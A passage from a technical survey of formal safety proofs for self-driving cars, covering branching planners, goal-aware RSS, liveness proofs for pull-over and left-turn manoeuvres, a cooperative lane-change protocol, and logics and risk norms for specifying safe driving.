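Da's theorem holds only if the future that happens is in $F$. In the pedestrian example, the planner's $F$ contained two futures, one in which the pedestrian shows an intention to cross within 1.3 seconds and one in which the pedestrian never crosses. Suppose the pedestrian stands still, the car drives on, and the pedestrian then steps out, which the car recognises after 1.6 seconds, too late to stop. The car followed the strategy at every step, and the strategy met both requirements for the futures in $F$, but $F$ did not include this one.

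With this future added to the set, the car can't hold 10 m/s all the way, because the pedestrian may step out at any moment until the car has passed. It has to slow down or leave more room, as it would for a hidden pedestrian. Waiting to decide works well when people commit themselves visibly, as a driver does by steering into another lane, but less well when they can change their minds after the car has chosen its branch.

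The learned ranges in Yang and colleagues have the same weakness. Their proof for normal driving requires that no driver leaves the learned range during the planning horizon. A driver who brakes hard for the first time violates that condition, and the software enlarges the range only after the braking has begun. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned range. They could start with the worst case instead, but the car would lose much of the speed the method was meant to gain.

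### Too many branches to compute

Six predictions for each of 12 road users give $6^{12}$ combinations, or about 2.2 billion. Da expects most urban scenes to involve no more than one road user of immediate concern, in which case a single fork requires at most twice as much computation as one trajectory. The merging test already needed four branches, because two vehicles could each do two things.

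Planners therefore have to discard or combine futures, and Zheng and colleagues warn that this can remove a critical one. Merging corridors is a careful way to combine futures because the merged corridor still covers both predictions. But when more corridors remained than the planner could handle, Bouzidi and colleagues kept the most probable ones, so the planner could still ignore an unlikely but dangerous future.

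Planners that learn from data usually sample a few futures instead. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generates three versions of the next four seconds, each with three continuations, and chooses the plan with the best average score. On one set of scenarios in the nuPlan simulator, it scored 79.0 out of 100 overall, compared with 75.3 for a similar planner that didn't branch. An average is a weaker standard than Da's second requirement, because a plan can do badly in one future and still be chosen. The continuations of each version also share the same first four seconds, which is longer than the whole encounter in the pedestrian example. Zhong and colleagues list the fixed branching time as a limitation and add that the method may fail if none of the sampled futures is feasible.

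### When the reaction changes the future

Other people respond to the car, so its choice of branch can change the behaviour that the branch was planned for. Zheng and colleagues call a planner *passive* if it treats others' behaviour as a forecast and *active* if it models how that behaviour depends on the car. Most of the planners described above are passive.

Da's proof still holds here if $F$ contains everything that others might do in response, because it doesn't depend on why $f^*$ happened. It is dangerous, though, for a planner to leave out a future because it predicts that its own move will prevent it. The overtaking test made this kind of assumption, since the slow vehicle never changed lanes when the car was about to pass. The slow vehicle changed lanes in 66 percent of runs with the slower planner and in 42 percent with the faster one, presumably because the faster car left it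 less opportunity. On a real road, a driver who hadn't checked the mirror might pull out even as a car was about to pass.

Two planners can also deadlock if each keeps both "go" and "yield" open until the other has shown what it will do, because neither gives the other any information. An active planner can edge forward to find out how the other driver responds. Equilibrium models also try to predict that response. Zheng and colleagues caution that modelling the interaction doesn't by itself make a plan safe, since the model may be wrong.

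The blocked left turn combines these difficulties. Suppose the car approaches the oncoming lane at 4 m/s, has a sensing delay of 0.3 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s². It needs about 4 metres to stop, so until it is 4 metres from the lane, it can plan to complete the turn if the space in the side street is still free and to stop before the lane if another driver takes it.

If the futures in $F$ include an oncoming driver who doesn't brake, CRS allows the car to pass that point only if the space can't disappear or the car has another way to clear the lane in time. If every oncoming driver in $F$ brakes when necessary, CRS allows the car to enter, lose its space and stop across the lane, because both requirements concern only collisions.

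## Proving that a sequence of manoeuvres reaches its goal

To rule out a turn that leaves the car across the oncoming lane, engineers need a proof about where the car ends up. For the blocked left turn, the two properties to prove are:

- *Safety*: the car and an oncoming vehicle are never in the same place at the same time.
- *Liveness*: the car eventually gets all the way into the side street.

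A car can break a safety property in a single moment, so a recording of a crash shows that it did. No recording can show that the car broke the liveness property, because the car might still complete the turn after the recording stops. A car that never leaves the stop line satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. Adding a useful prohibition such as "Never stop in the oncoming lane" doesn't change this, because it is another safety property, and a car that never moves obeys it too. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, therefore argues that a car must pursue both kinds of goal together.

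Unlike a requirement to complete the turn "eventually", a requirement to complete it within two minutes sets a deadline. Strictly speaking, this makes it a safety property, because once two minutes have passed we can tell whether the car has broken it, but the car can't satisfy it by standing still.

### A logic for manoeuvres

Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extend RSS so that its rules guarantee arrival as well as freedom from collisions. They start from Floyd–Hoare logic, which computer scientists use to prove that programs do what they should, and adapt it to programs that control a moving vehicle. The basic statement in their logic is

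$$\{A\}\;\alpha\;\{B\} : S.$$

It means that if the car starts manoeuvre $\alpha$ when condition $A$ is true, the manoeuvre ends, $B$ is true at that moment, and $S$ is true throughout. An original RSS rule fits this form, with the safe distance as $A$, the proper response as $\alpha$ and the absence of collisions as $S$. Goal-aware RSS uses $B$ to state the goal.

For example, a car approaches a stop line at 10 m/s on an empty road. The manoeuvre $\alpha$ is to hold this speed until the line is 10 metres away, then brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops. $B$ is "the car is stationary at the line", and $S$ is "the car has not crossed the line". The statement is true if $A$ is "the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is at least 10 metres from the line", because braking takes exactly 10 metres.

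This is partly a liveness statement because it requires the manoeuvre to end. To prove that the manoeuvre ends, an engineer finds a quantity that falls at or above a fixed rate, such as the distance left to drive. If 50 metres remain and the car never goes slower than 5 m/s, this stage must end within 10 seconds. The proof that $S$ stays true uses an invariant, as in RSS.

Proofs of short manoeuvres combine into proofs of longer ones:

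$$\{A\}\,\alpha\,\{B\}:S \;\;\text{and}\;\; \{B\}\,\beta\,\{C\}:S \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \{A\}\,\alpha;\beta\,\{C\}:S.$$

Here $\alpha;\beta$ means "do $\alpha$, then $\beta$". The first manoeuvre must end in a situation from which the second can safely start.

### Pulling over, worked out backwards

The main test case is a car that has to pull over. A car that lets its driver look away needs to be able to do this, for instance if the driver doesn't take over when asked. The car is in the first of three lanes and must stop at a given point in the third, which is the hard shoulder. One vehicle is ahead of it in its own lane, and two more are in the middle lane, one ahead of the other.

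The car can speed up and merge ahead of the rear vehicle, or slow down and merge behind it. If it speeds up, it may overrun the stopping point. RSS can prevent a dangerous merge, but it has no rule for choosing between these options. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that following the original rules is necessary but not enough to achieve the goal.

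Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, derives a rule in four steps. The first is to split the task into stages, each with its own goal and its own vehicles to avoid:

| Stage | If the car merges ahead of the rear vehicle | If the car merges behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare in the first lane | Make room to both vehicles in the middle lane and match the front one's speed | Make room to the rear vehicle and slow to the minimum speed |
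| Change to the middle lane | Keep away from the front vehicle and the one in the first lane | Keep away from the rear vehicle and the one in the first lane |
| Change to the shoulder | Keep away from the front vehicle | Keep away from the rear vehicle |
| Stop | Come to rest at the given point | Come to rest at the given point |

The second step is to choose a way of driving for each stage, such as "brake, then hold this speed". The third is to work backwards from the goal. The engineer calculates the situations from which the car can stop at the right point, adds reaching one of them to the previous stage's goal, and continues this way back to the first stage.

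As an invented example, suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, takes three seconds to change lanes and brakes at 4 m/s². The rear vehicle in the middle lane is overtaking at 14 m/s and has just pulled clear of the car's front bumper. The car will merge behind it once the gap reaches 9.7 metres, the RSS safe distance for these speeds with the values used earlier. The gap grows by 4 metres per second, so it reaches that distance in 2.4 seconds.

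| Stage, from last to first | Distance the stage uses | Distance from the stopping point at which it must start |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the shoulder | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Change to the shoulder | 30 m | 42.5 m |
| Change to the middle lane | 30 m | 72.5 m |
| Wait for the gap | 24.1 m | 96.6 m |

The car is therefore guaranteed to arrive this way only if it starts at least 96.6 metres before the stopping point. At 90 metres, no collision is expected and every RSS distance may be safe, but the car is not guaranteed to reach the stopping point this way.

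The fourth step is to combine the results. Merging ahead has its own starting condition, and so does each variation in how the car prepares. The complete rule is satisfied if at least one of these conditions is true, and the proper response is to carry out a sequence whose condition is true.

Like the original RSS condition, the new one refers only to the present, yet in the example it covers about 11 seconds of driving and four manoeuvres. A check on the present can therefore secure a whole strategy if it is derived from the strategy's goal. The original RSS conditions cannot do this because they are derived from braking alone.

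The derivation also depends on a simplified model. Hasuo and colleagues describe sideways position only by lane, and they count a car changing lanes as being in both. The goal comes from outside the proof, and pulling over is not always right. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over with an injured pedestrian trapped underneath.

### Three versions of the same car

Hasuo and colleagues used their rules in a runtime filter and concluded that goal-aware RSS is effective at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. Hasuo illustrates this with two simulated situations, each driven by a planner alone, by the same planner with a filter based on original RSS, and by the planner with a goal-aware filter:

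| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | Cut in dangerously | Arrived safely but slowly |
| With original RSS | Never reached the shoulder | Arrived safely but slowly |
| With goal-aware RSS | Braked, merged behind the other vehicle and arrived | Accelerated, merged ahead of the other vehicle and arrived |

In the first situation, the original RSS filter prevented the dangerous merge but had no alternative manoeuvre. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found the same weakness in their guard. The goal-aware filter contains a plan for this one task, so it can take over and complete it. In the second situation, the filter was less cautious than the planner because merging ahead had been proved to work.

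These two situations are illustrations and can't show how often the goal-aware filter would help. They also favour the filter, because engineers had derived its rule for exactly this road layout and these three vehicles.

### When the other vehicles change speed

The proof of arrival assumes that the three other vehicles each hold a constant speed. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) address the case where they don't by extending the logic so that each statement separates what the car assumes about others from what it guarantees in return.

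Their simplest example has two cars in one lane. The rear car wants to stop at or beyond a certain point. Its plan is to slow to a set minimum speed, hold that speed until it reaches the point, and then brake to a stop. The plan works as long as the front car stays above the minimum speed. If the front car drops below it, the rear car abandons the plan and brakes to a stop at once. Eberhart and colleagues prove two guarantees for this combination:

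- If the front car stays above the minimum speed, the rear car reaches the point without a collision.
- If the front car slows down more than that, the rear car still stops without a collision, but perhaps short of the point.

The pull-over uses three layers of control. An ordinary planner drives while the goal-aware condition is true with some margin. When the margin runs out, a goal-aware controller takes over and carries out one of the proved sequences. If another vehicle then changes speed, or a distance becomes too short, a controller based on original RSS takes over and prioritises avoiding a collision. Each layer hands control back once its condition for doing so is met with a wider margin, so that small fluctuations don't make the car switch back and forth.

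Both guarantees also hold for this design. If the other vehicles hold their speed, the car stops at the chosen point. If they don't, it still keeps a safe distance from vehicles ahead, provided that no vehicle hits it from behind.

For the complete design, however, the first guarantee is conditional. Eberhart and colleagues prove where a run will end, provided that it ends. An unknown planner might never finish, and two controllers might hand control back and forth forever. To prevent endless switching, they suggest either limiting the number of switches or setting both a minimum time for each of the backup controller's turns and an overall time limit. Once the limit is reached, the backup keeps control until it finishes. The switching then stops, but if the controller that keeps control only avoids collisions, the car may not reach its goal.

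Eberhart and colleagues tested the design in simulation with a research planner from the car maker Mazda. They varied the stopping point, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other vehicles braked. The car had no collisions, and it reached the stopping point in every setting in which no other vehicle braked. They don't state how many settings they tried or how often the car reached the stopping point when another vehicle did brake.

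They describe two runs of the second kind. In both, the car starts at 14 m/s and the other vehicles at 10 m/s. In the middle lane, the rear vehicle is almost level with the car and the front one is 30 metres ahead.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the stopping point | 180 m | 120 m |
| Braking by the front vehicle in the middle lane | 0.5 s at 3 m/s² | 2 s at 3 m/s² |
| First response | Begin to merge ahead of the rear vehicle, then brake in the first lane | The same |
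| Response after the braking ends | Merge ahead of the rear vehicle after all | Merge behind the rear vehicle |
| Result | Reaches the stopping point | Reaches the stopping point |

The second run shows why it is useful to have several proved sequences. After the longer braking, merging ahead was no longer safe, but the controller determined that the condition for merging behind was true.

The guarantee of arrival is still much more fragile than the guarantee against collisions. RSS allows a vehicle ahead to brake at up to the assumed maximum, whereas the proof of arrival assumes that other vehicles hold a perfectly constant speed, which real drivers rarely do for 11 seconds. In ordinary traffic, the car would therefore depend mostly on the guarantee against collisions. It would also have a good chance of arriving, but nobody has proved or measured that chance.

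### A turn across oncoming traffic

Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, apply the method to an intersection. They model left-hand traffic, so the turn across the oncoming lane is a right turn. An intersection is harder to analyse because the two vehicles can enter and leave the shared area in many different orders, and each can start braking at a different point in that order. They describe each vehicle's position, speed and reaction time in a small separate model, and software joins the models and works backwards through the possible sequences of events.

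The researchers ask when the turning car can safely respond to danger by braking as hard as it can. This isn't always safe, because the car might stop in the oncoming lane just as the other vehicle arrives. The other vehicle may speed up, slow down or hold its speed until it detects the car in the shared area, and must then brake after its reaction time. To cover everything the other vehicle might do, the software tracks its fastest and slowest possible motion.

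The software took a couple of minutes to produce a condition on the two positions and speeds, using some simple facts that the researchers supplied. The researchers then tested the condition in 2,916 starting situations, simulating eight oncoming drivers in each, for a total of 23,328 runs. The drivers' behaviour ranged from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s².

| | At least one collision in eight runs | No collision in eight runs |
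|---|---|---|
| Condition true | 0 situations | 2,296 situations |
| Condition false | 558 situations | 62 situations |

The proof already implies the zero, so the rejected situations are more informative. Only 62 of the 620 seemed to be false alarms, which means the condition isn't much stricter than it needs to be. Even some of those 62 might lead to a collision if the oncoming driver behaved in a way the researchers didn't try.

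This result covers only safety. The goal part of the statement is empty, and a run counts as finished once both vehicles have stopped. In the proof, a run is a success even if the turning car stops across the oncoming lane, provided the oncoming driver stops in time. The car could instead accelerate to clear the junction. Haydon and colleagues suggest that engineers could derive the condition for this response in the same way and let the car choose between the two.

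A goal-aware rule for the blocked left turn would also have to require the car to end up in the side street. The car can finish the last stage only if the side street has a free car length, so engineers working backwards from that stage would make this space part of the condition for entering the oncoming lane. The requirement to keep the junction clear would then follow from the goal, and engineers would not have to add it separately.

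The proof would need two more assumptions. The first is that nobody takes the space in the side street during the five seconds of the turn, or that the car can still stop before the oncoming lane if somebody does. The second is that a long enough gap in the oncoming traffic will eventually coincide with a free space in the side street. If the queue never moves, no strategy can complete the turn, so a proof of liveness always depends on other people making progress too.

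### A protocol that every car follows

Cai and colleagues avoid such assumptions about other drivers by giving every car the same rules. When lane changes conflict, the car that has waited longest has priority. Of the work described so far, only theirs includes a proof that every car on a road network both stays safe and reaches its destination.

The cars move on a grid in discrete time steps. In each step, they choose actions in turn, with cars further ahead choosing first. Each car selects a preferred action by ranking its options against ten rules in order of importance. A car whose preferred action is a lane change sends a request to any car level with it or behind it whose preferred action conflicts with its own. It is not allowed to send one if the other car couldn't make enough room even by braking fully.

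Each car counts the steps since it last made forward progress. The car with the highest count in a conflict wins, with ties broken by identity number. A car that has received a request and loses must brake.

The safety proof is an induction like the one for RSS. The invariant is that every car could brake to a stop without hitting anything. The protocol permits only actions that cause no collision and preserve this invariant for every car.

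Cai and colleagues prove that every car arrives by taking the roads in order, starting with those that don't depend on any other road being clear. On a road where cars leave the network, the car nearest its exit can always get there eventually, then the next nearest, and so on. On a road that leads to an intersection, the first car eventually gets a green light and room on the far side, and those behind it follow. The waiting counts ensure that no car keeps losing conflicts forever. If the roads form a loop, the order has no starting point, so the proof also requires that there be too few cars to fill the smallest loop.

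Both theorems rest on a long list of assumptions:

- Every car follows the protocol, and all the cars have the same braking, acceleration and steering abilities.
- Cars learn each other's intentions and waiting counts without error.
- Each car can see far enough to judge its next move, including across intersections.
- Every intersection has traffic lights, which prevent collisions between cars that obey them and stay red long enough for waiting cars to change lanes.
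- Roads have at most two lanes in each direction, with no obstacles on them.
- Every car starts in a place of its own with enough room to brake.

The first assumption matters most because, in a proof about all the cars at once, each step relies on every other car having followed the rules in the step before. If one driver changes lanes without asking, the car behind may not have room to stop, in which case the invariant fails.

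In their simulations of denser traffic, Cai and colleagues saw no collisions in 100 runs of 250 time steps on each of three maps. On average, 77 percent of cars had arrived by the end on a straight road, 36 percent on a small grid of city blocks and 43 percent on a large one. The remaining cars were not necessarily stuck, because new ones kept entering until the end and had little time to finish. The low figures still illustrate a weakness of the theorem, which guarantees that cars will eventually arrive but sets no limit on how long they may take.

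The protocol solves the blocked left turn mostly by assuming conditions that remove its difficulties. It assumes that traffic lights keep crossing streams apart, so no car has to judge a gap in oncoming traffic.

### What such proofs cost

The National Institute of Informatics (2022), in *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, estimated that its researchers' method and software cut the time needed to derive and prove the rule for one complex scene to a few weeks. At three weeks each, one team could work through 37 scenes, one for each typical pre-crash situation on the US regulator's list, in a little over two years. That is feasible for an industry, especially as the rules don't depend on the make of car and a regulator could reuse them for years. But each situation has many versions, with different numbers of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and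 the proof for one version doesn't automatically cover another.

The work described here covers far less than that list. It includes following a car in a single lane, one pull-over with three other vehicles, and one response to one kind of turn. Unnoticed gaps in coverage can be dangerous. Haydon and colleagues cite tests in which the CARLA simulator's built-in driver behaved dangerously at an intersection, even with an RSS software library as a safeguard. They say this happened because the library in effect applied the rule for following another car.

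People still do much of the creative work. For the pull-over, engineers choose the stages and how the car drives in each one, while software helps with the calculations and checks each step of the proof. For the intersection, researchers build the model, choose the response to analyse and supply some facts, and the software then derives the condition without further help. Hasuo points out that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Outsiders could therefore verify a published rule without repeating the work.

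In mixed traffic, the layered design of Eberhart and colleagues loses its guarantee of arrival as soon as a human driver changes speed, but it can still avoid a collision with a vehicle ahead that stays within the RSS limits. The protocol of Cai and colleagues has no such fallback in its theorems. A car that follows it among human drivers can still brake when something goes wrong, but neither theorem applies. In a 2021 poster about the project, Cai and colleagues list as one difficulty that other road users can deliberately make safety impossible.

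## Ways to write down what a safe strategy is

To prove that a strategy is safe, one must first write down what it has to achieve. The familiar rule that drivers should not enter an intersection unless they can leave it would prevent most blocked left turns, but "can" is ambiguous. It might mean that the side street has a free space now, that the car will get out within a few seconds, or that the car has a way out whatever other people do. Anyone who turns the rule into a formal specification has to choose one of these meanings.

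Researchers have proposed several forms for such specifications. With invented numbers, the rule might look like this:

| Form | The requirement |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Whenever the car enters the intersection, it is out again within 8 seconds |
| Logic of obligation | The car ought to enter only if it can leave, and if it gets stuck, it ought to leave as soon as it can |
| Ranked rules | Keeping the intersection clear matters less than avoiding collisions and more than saving time |
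| Numerical risk limit | By getting stuck in intersections, the car forces others into at most 400 emergency stops per million hours |

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Three of them are enough for most traffic rules:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Box p$ | Always $p$ | The car never touches another vehicle |
| $\Diamond p$ | Eventually $p$ | The car gets into the side street |
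| $p\;\mathcal{U}\;q$ | $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true | The car stays out of the intersection until the side street has a free space |

In standard temporal logic, the "until" in the last example also requires a space to become free at some point, so a car that waits for a queue that never moves violates the formula. A weaker version of "until" drops that requirement. Under both versions, a car can satisfy the formula without ever turning, so engineers have to add the "eventually" formula.

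Linear temporal logic, the basic version, covers only the order of events. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds seconds and measured quantities, so the rule can become

$$\Box\,\bigl(\text{enter} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,8]}\,(d > 0)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the edge of the intersection to the car's rear bumper, positive once the car is out. STL also gives a score for how clearly a drive meets a formula. If the bumper gets 1.5 metres past the edge within 8 seconds, the turn scores +1.5, and if the car gets stuck 2 metres short, it scores −2. In *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) found that researchers preferred STL for traffic rules. One reason is that a planner can try to maximise this score.

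A safety rule can lose some of its meaning when it is translated into Signal Temporal Logic (STL). *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) explains that "never cause a collision" becomes "never be in a collision" in STL.

 A parked car that somebody else hits would violate that version. Engineers also have to choose how many seconds the formula covers.

A formula in linear temporal logic or STL is true or false of a single drive. A drive can satisfy the 8-second rule even if the car enters a blocked intersection and gets out in time only because the queue happens to move. A strategy satisfies the rule only if every drive it could produce does, and checking this requires a model of what other road users might do. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to use such a model. *Verification*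 either confirms that a given strategy meets the specification or produces a counterexample. *Synthesis* starts from the specification and produces either a strategy or evidence that none exists. Given only the 8-second rule, synthesis could return "never enter". If engineers add "eventually turn", synthesis may find no strategy, because the model may allow another driver to take the free space every time.

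Neither of these logics can express the "can" in the original rule. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that linear temporal logic cannot state that a robot can always still reach a place. Computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, can state this. In that logic, the rule would require that whenever the car has entered, at least one possible future leads out. This is too weak, because it is always possible that the queue will move. Requiring a way out whatever other drivers do is too strict, because one of them might take any free space.

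### Contracts between road users

Engineers can avoid both extremes by stating which assumptions about other road users the car may rely on. *Control Barrier Function Contracts for Vehicular Mission Planning* (2022) defines a *contract* as a set of assumptions about the surroundings, paired with guarantees that hold as long as the assumptions do. For the left turn, the assumption might be that nobody takes the free space once the car has begun to turn, and the guarantee might be that the car will be out of the intersection within 8 seconds.

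Arechiga (2019), in *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote a set of such contracts for driving software that prevent collisions if all road users follow them. Like the RSS theorem about universal compliance, this guarantee is weak on roads with human drivers, who may not follow them. Arechiga also showed how to use the contracts to evaluate driving software, and gave preliminary evidence that they are no more restrictive than existing safety guidelines for human drivers.

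If a contract requires the car to behave correctly only as long as all other road users always do, one driver's mistake releases the car from every duty, even if the car blocked the intersection before the mistake. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore proposes contracts that take into account the order in which the car and its surroundings act.

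Software can check some of these formulas while the car drives. It can evaluate "Enter only if the side street has a free space" immediately, but it may not be able to evaluate the 8-second rule until the time is up. That is too late to prevent a violation, so a planner has to apply the rule to predicted trajectories. Recordings are easier to check. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi et al.) writes the RSS rules as STL contracts and tests recorded human driving against them.

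The numbers in a formula can come from engineers or from the law. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff based their rules on German traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. They object that RSS has no such legal basis. They tested their rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users, but left out congestion and waiting inside an intersection, so their work doesn't cover the blocked left turn.

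### A logic of obligation

Temporal logic describes what happens, which is different from what a car ought to do. If "always" meant "ought", a car would do everything it ought to do and could never break a rule. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) instead uses a logic designed for obligations.

Their logic gives a value to each future in a tree of possible futures. One action is better than another if it leads to better futures whatever the other road users do, and an action is *optimal* if no available action is better. The car ought to bring about $A$ if every optimal action guarantees $A$. Suppose a car could stay behind a slow vehicle or overtake in the oncoming lane. If the futures in which it stays behind have higher values, it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the same method produces a new duty to get back into its lane. Similarly,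 a car stuck in an intersection would have a new duty to clear it if the values favour doing so.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied this logic to the common-sense rules behind RSS and found three problems:

- **A duty that is impossible to meet.** "Do not hit someone from behind" still applies when a collision has become unavoidable. They replace it with a duty not to bring about such a collision deliberately, which a car can always meet.
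- **A duty to control other people.** If right of way is given and not taken, each car ought either to stay back or to have everyone's permission to go. A car sliding on a wet road can't stay back, so its remaining duty is to make everybody else yield. Their repair has two parts. The road users as a group must give priority to somebody, and each car may go only if it has priority.
- **Permission to contribute to other people's crashes.** A driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the next driver to brake too, and a third driver may then run into the second. RSS checks only pairs that include the car itself, so it doesn't hold the first driver responsible.

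The first two problems concern the wording of the rules more than the mathematics of RSS, which the analysis deliberately leaves out. Formally, a rear car must brake at a set rate, and it can usually do that even when a crash is unavoidable. The repair to the first rule also has a drawback, because it removes the duty once the collision is inevitable. Engineers must then find out separately how the car got into that position, and the cause may be a poor strategy.

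The third problem applies to the left turn, where the oncoming driver may brake for the stuck car and get hit from behind. But the formal argument is weaker than it seems, because in this logic a car "sees to" an accident only if its action leads to one whatever the others do. In the braking example, the third driver might still stop in time.

This logic represents branching futures, so designers can use it to judge a choice before anyone knows the outcome. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an algorithm that checks at design time whether a model of the car has a given obligation, but not whether the car fulfils it on the road. The car's obligations depend on the values that the designers assign to the futures. If they value futures only by time to collision, for instance, the car may have no obligation to keep an intersection clear when oncoming traffic is far away.

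### Ranked rules

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where one official handbook requires drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle and another prohibits crossing a double white line. If somebody has parked badly on a narrow road with such a line, a car can't get past without breaking one of these rules.

An order of priority settles the matter. The planner compares its options on the most important rule, keeps those that do best, and uses the next rule to choose among them. Suppose the road is clear and the car has three options, none of which risks a collision:

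| Option | Missing from the one-metre gap | Time spent across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.6 m | 0 s | None |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 4 s | None |
| Wait behind the parked vehicle | 0 m | 0 s | Unlimited |

The choice depends entirely on the order of the rules:

| Order, most important first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Gap, progress, line | Crosses the line |
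| Gap, line, progress | Waits |
| Line, progress, gap | Squeezes past |

Ranking progress last here leaves the car stuck behind a parked vehicle until that vehicle moves.

Mehdipour and colleagues describe a general format for such priorities, the *rulebook*, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019. They also describe a test by Xiao and colleagues that uses ranked rules to pass or fail a completed drive. A drive fails if the car could have followed another trajectory that broke only less important rules. Under this test, a car stuck across the oncoming lane fails, because waiting at the line would only have delayed it. Because the test uses hindsight, it could also fail a car that entered when the side street had room and then lost the space to another driver, even if the car's decision was reasonable.

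To judge a strategy, engineers must also decide how to compare sets of possible drives. Comparing the probability of breaking each rule, in strict order of priority, works badly because if avoiding collisions comes first, even a tiny increase in collision probability outweighs any amount of delay, and the car may never move. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites two other 2026 papers on planning with ranked STL rules, one of which deals with uncertain predictions.

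A planner can apply a ranking while driving if it can predict the result of each option. It is less clear who should set the ranking. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far self-driving cars should follow prioritised rules. In one project they describe, members of the public judged driving in 92 traffic scenarios, and researchers compared a rulebook with models learned from the answers. That could show whether a ranking matches public opinion, though people who judge a scene on a screen don't experience the delay or the risk.

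### Limits on how often harm may happen

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose specifying results instead of behaviour. Their norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm, from frightening a pedestrian to killing someone. Engineers then sort every possible incident into types and give each type a share of the limits. For each class of harm $j$, the total must stay below the limit $F_j$:

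$$\sum_{k} f_{j,k} < F_j,$$

where $f_{j,k}$ is how often incidents of type $k$ cause harm of class $j$.

To take an invented case, suppose the norm allows fewer than 10 light injuries per million hours of driving, and only two types of incident cause them:

| Incident type | Incidents per million hours | Share that cause a light injury | Light injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
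| The car gets stuck in an intersection and forces someone into an emergency stop | 400 | 1% | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 9.6 |

The car is just within the limit. If it waits more often for a free space and cuts the emergency stops to 50, the total falls to 6.1. The engineers can keep the lower total or let it rise partway back, for example by having the car drive slightly faster.

The main point of Warg and colleagues' proposal is that a self-driving car's exposure, meaning how often it gets into a dangerous situation, is partly a design choice. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 treats exposure as a given. For example, a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² is dangerous for a human driver who expects to be able to brake harder. A self-driving car that detects the fault can slow down and leave more room. If its planner also treats braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, the car will rarely need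 to exceed 4 m/s².

The norm also includes harm that RSS does not cover. It can set a limit on careless driving that forces others into emergency manoeuvres, and it has a category for incidents that the car causes between other people. Warg and colleagues admit that this category is harder to define. They tentatively treat a crash with several parties as the sum of separate two-party incidents.

A frequency limit applies to a strategy over many drives, so a single emergency stop can't show whether a car meets it. If incidents are independent, showing with 95 percent confidence that a car forces fewer than 400 emergency stops per million hours takes about 7,500 hours of driving without one. Engineers could measure near misses directly, but deaths are too rare for that, so they would need models and other evidence. The car also can't check a frequency while driving, so it has to estimate the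 risk of each choice.

Warg and colleagues don't set the limits. They expect society and customers to decide the highest acceptable risk, and the state of the art to determine the minimum safety developers must deliver. They acknowledge that stating a permitted number of deaths is controversial, but argue that current standards already accept some risk less openly. They also warn that a low total can hide an unfair distribution. For example, a norm would hardly be acceptable if deaths stayed within its limit but nearly all the victims were children.

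### Does RSS show that AI systems can be proved safe?

All these specifications could apply to a car whose planner is a neural network that nobody fully understands. In a 2024 online essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim uses such a car to answer doubts that proofs can be useful for AI in the physical world. Manheim proposes building a safety guarantee in layers. The car runs on a verified operating-system kernel, and engineers establish how often its sensors fail. A neural network drives, but a verified runtime filter blocks any command that would break the RSS rules. Manheim defines safe driving as not causing harm, since no car can stop a malicious driver from hitting it.

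The essay first stated that such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong, provided others followed the rules. A commenter, Oliver, objected that the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road layout, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. Oliver also argued that RSS could permit reckless driving near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. During the discussion, Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and listed more exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out in front of the car.

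RSS does mention pedestrians, contrary to Oliver's initial claim, but Oliver's point about reckless driving is sound. For example, the proof doesn't cover a child who steps out from behind a parked van, because RSS lets the car assume that nobody will step out.

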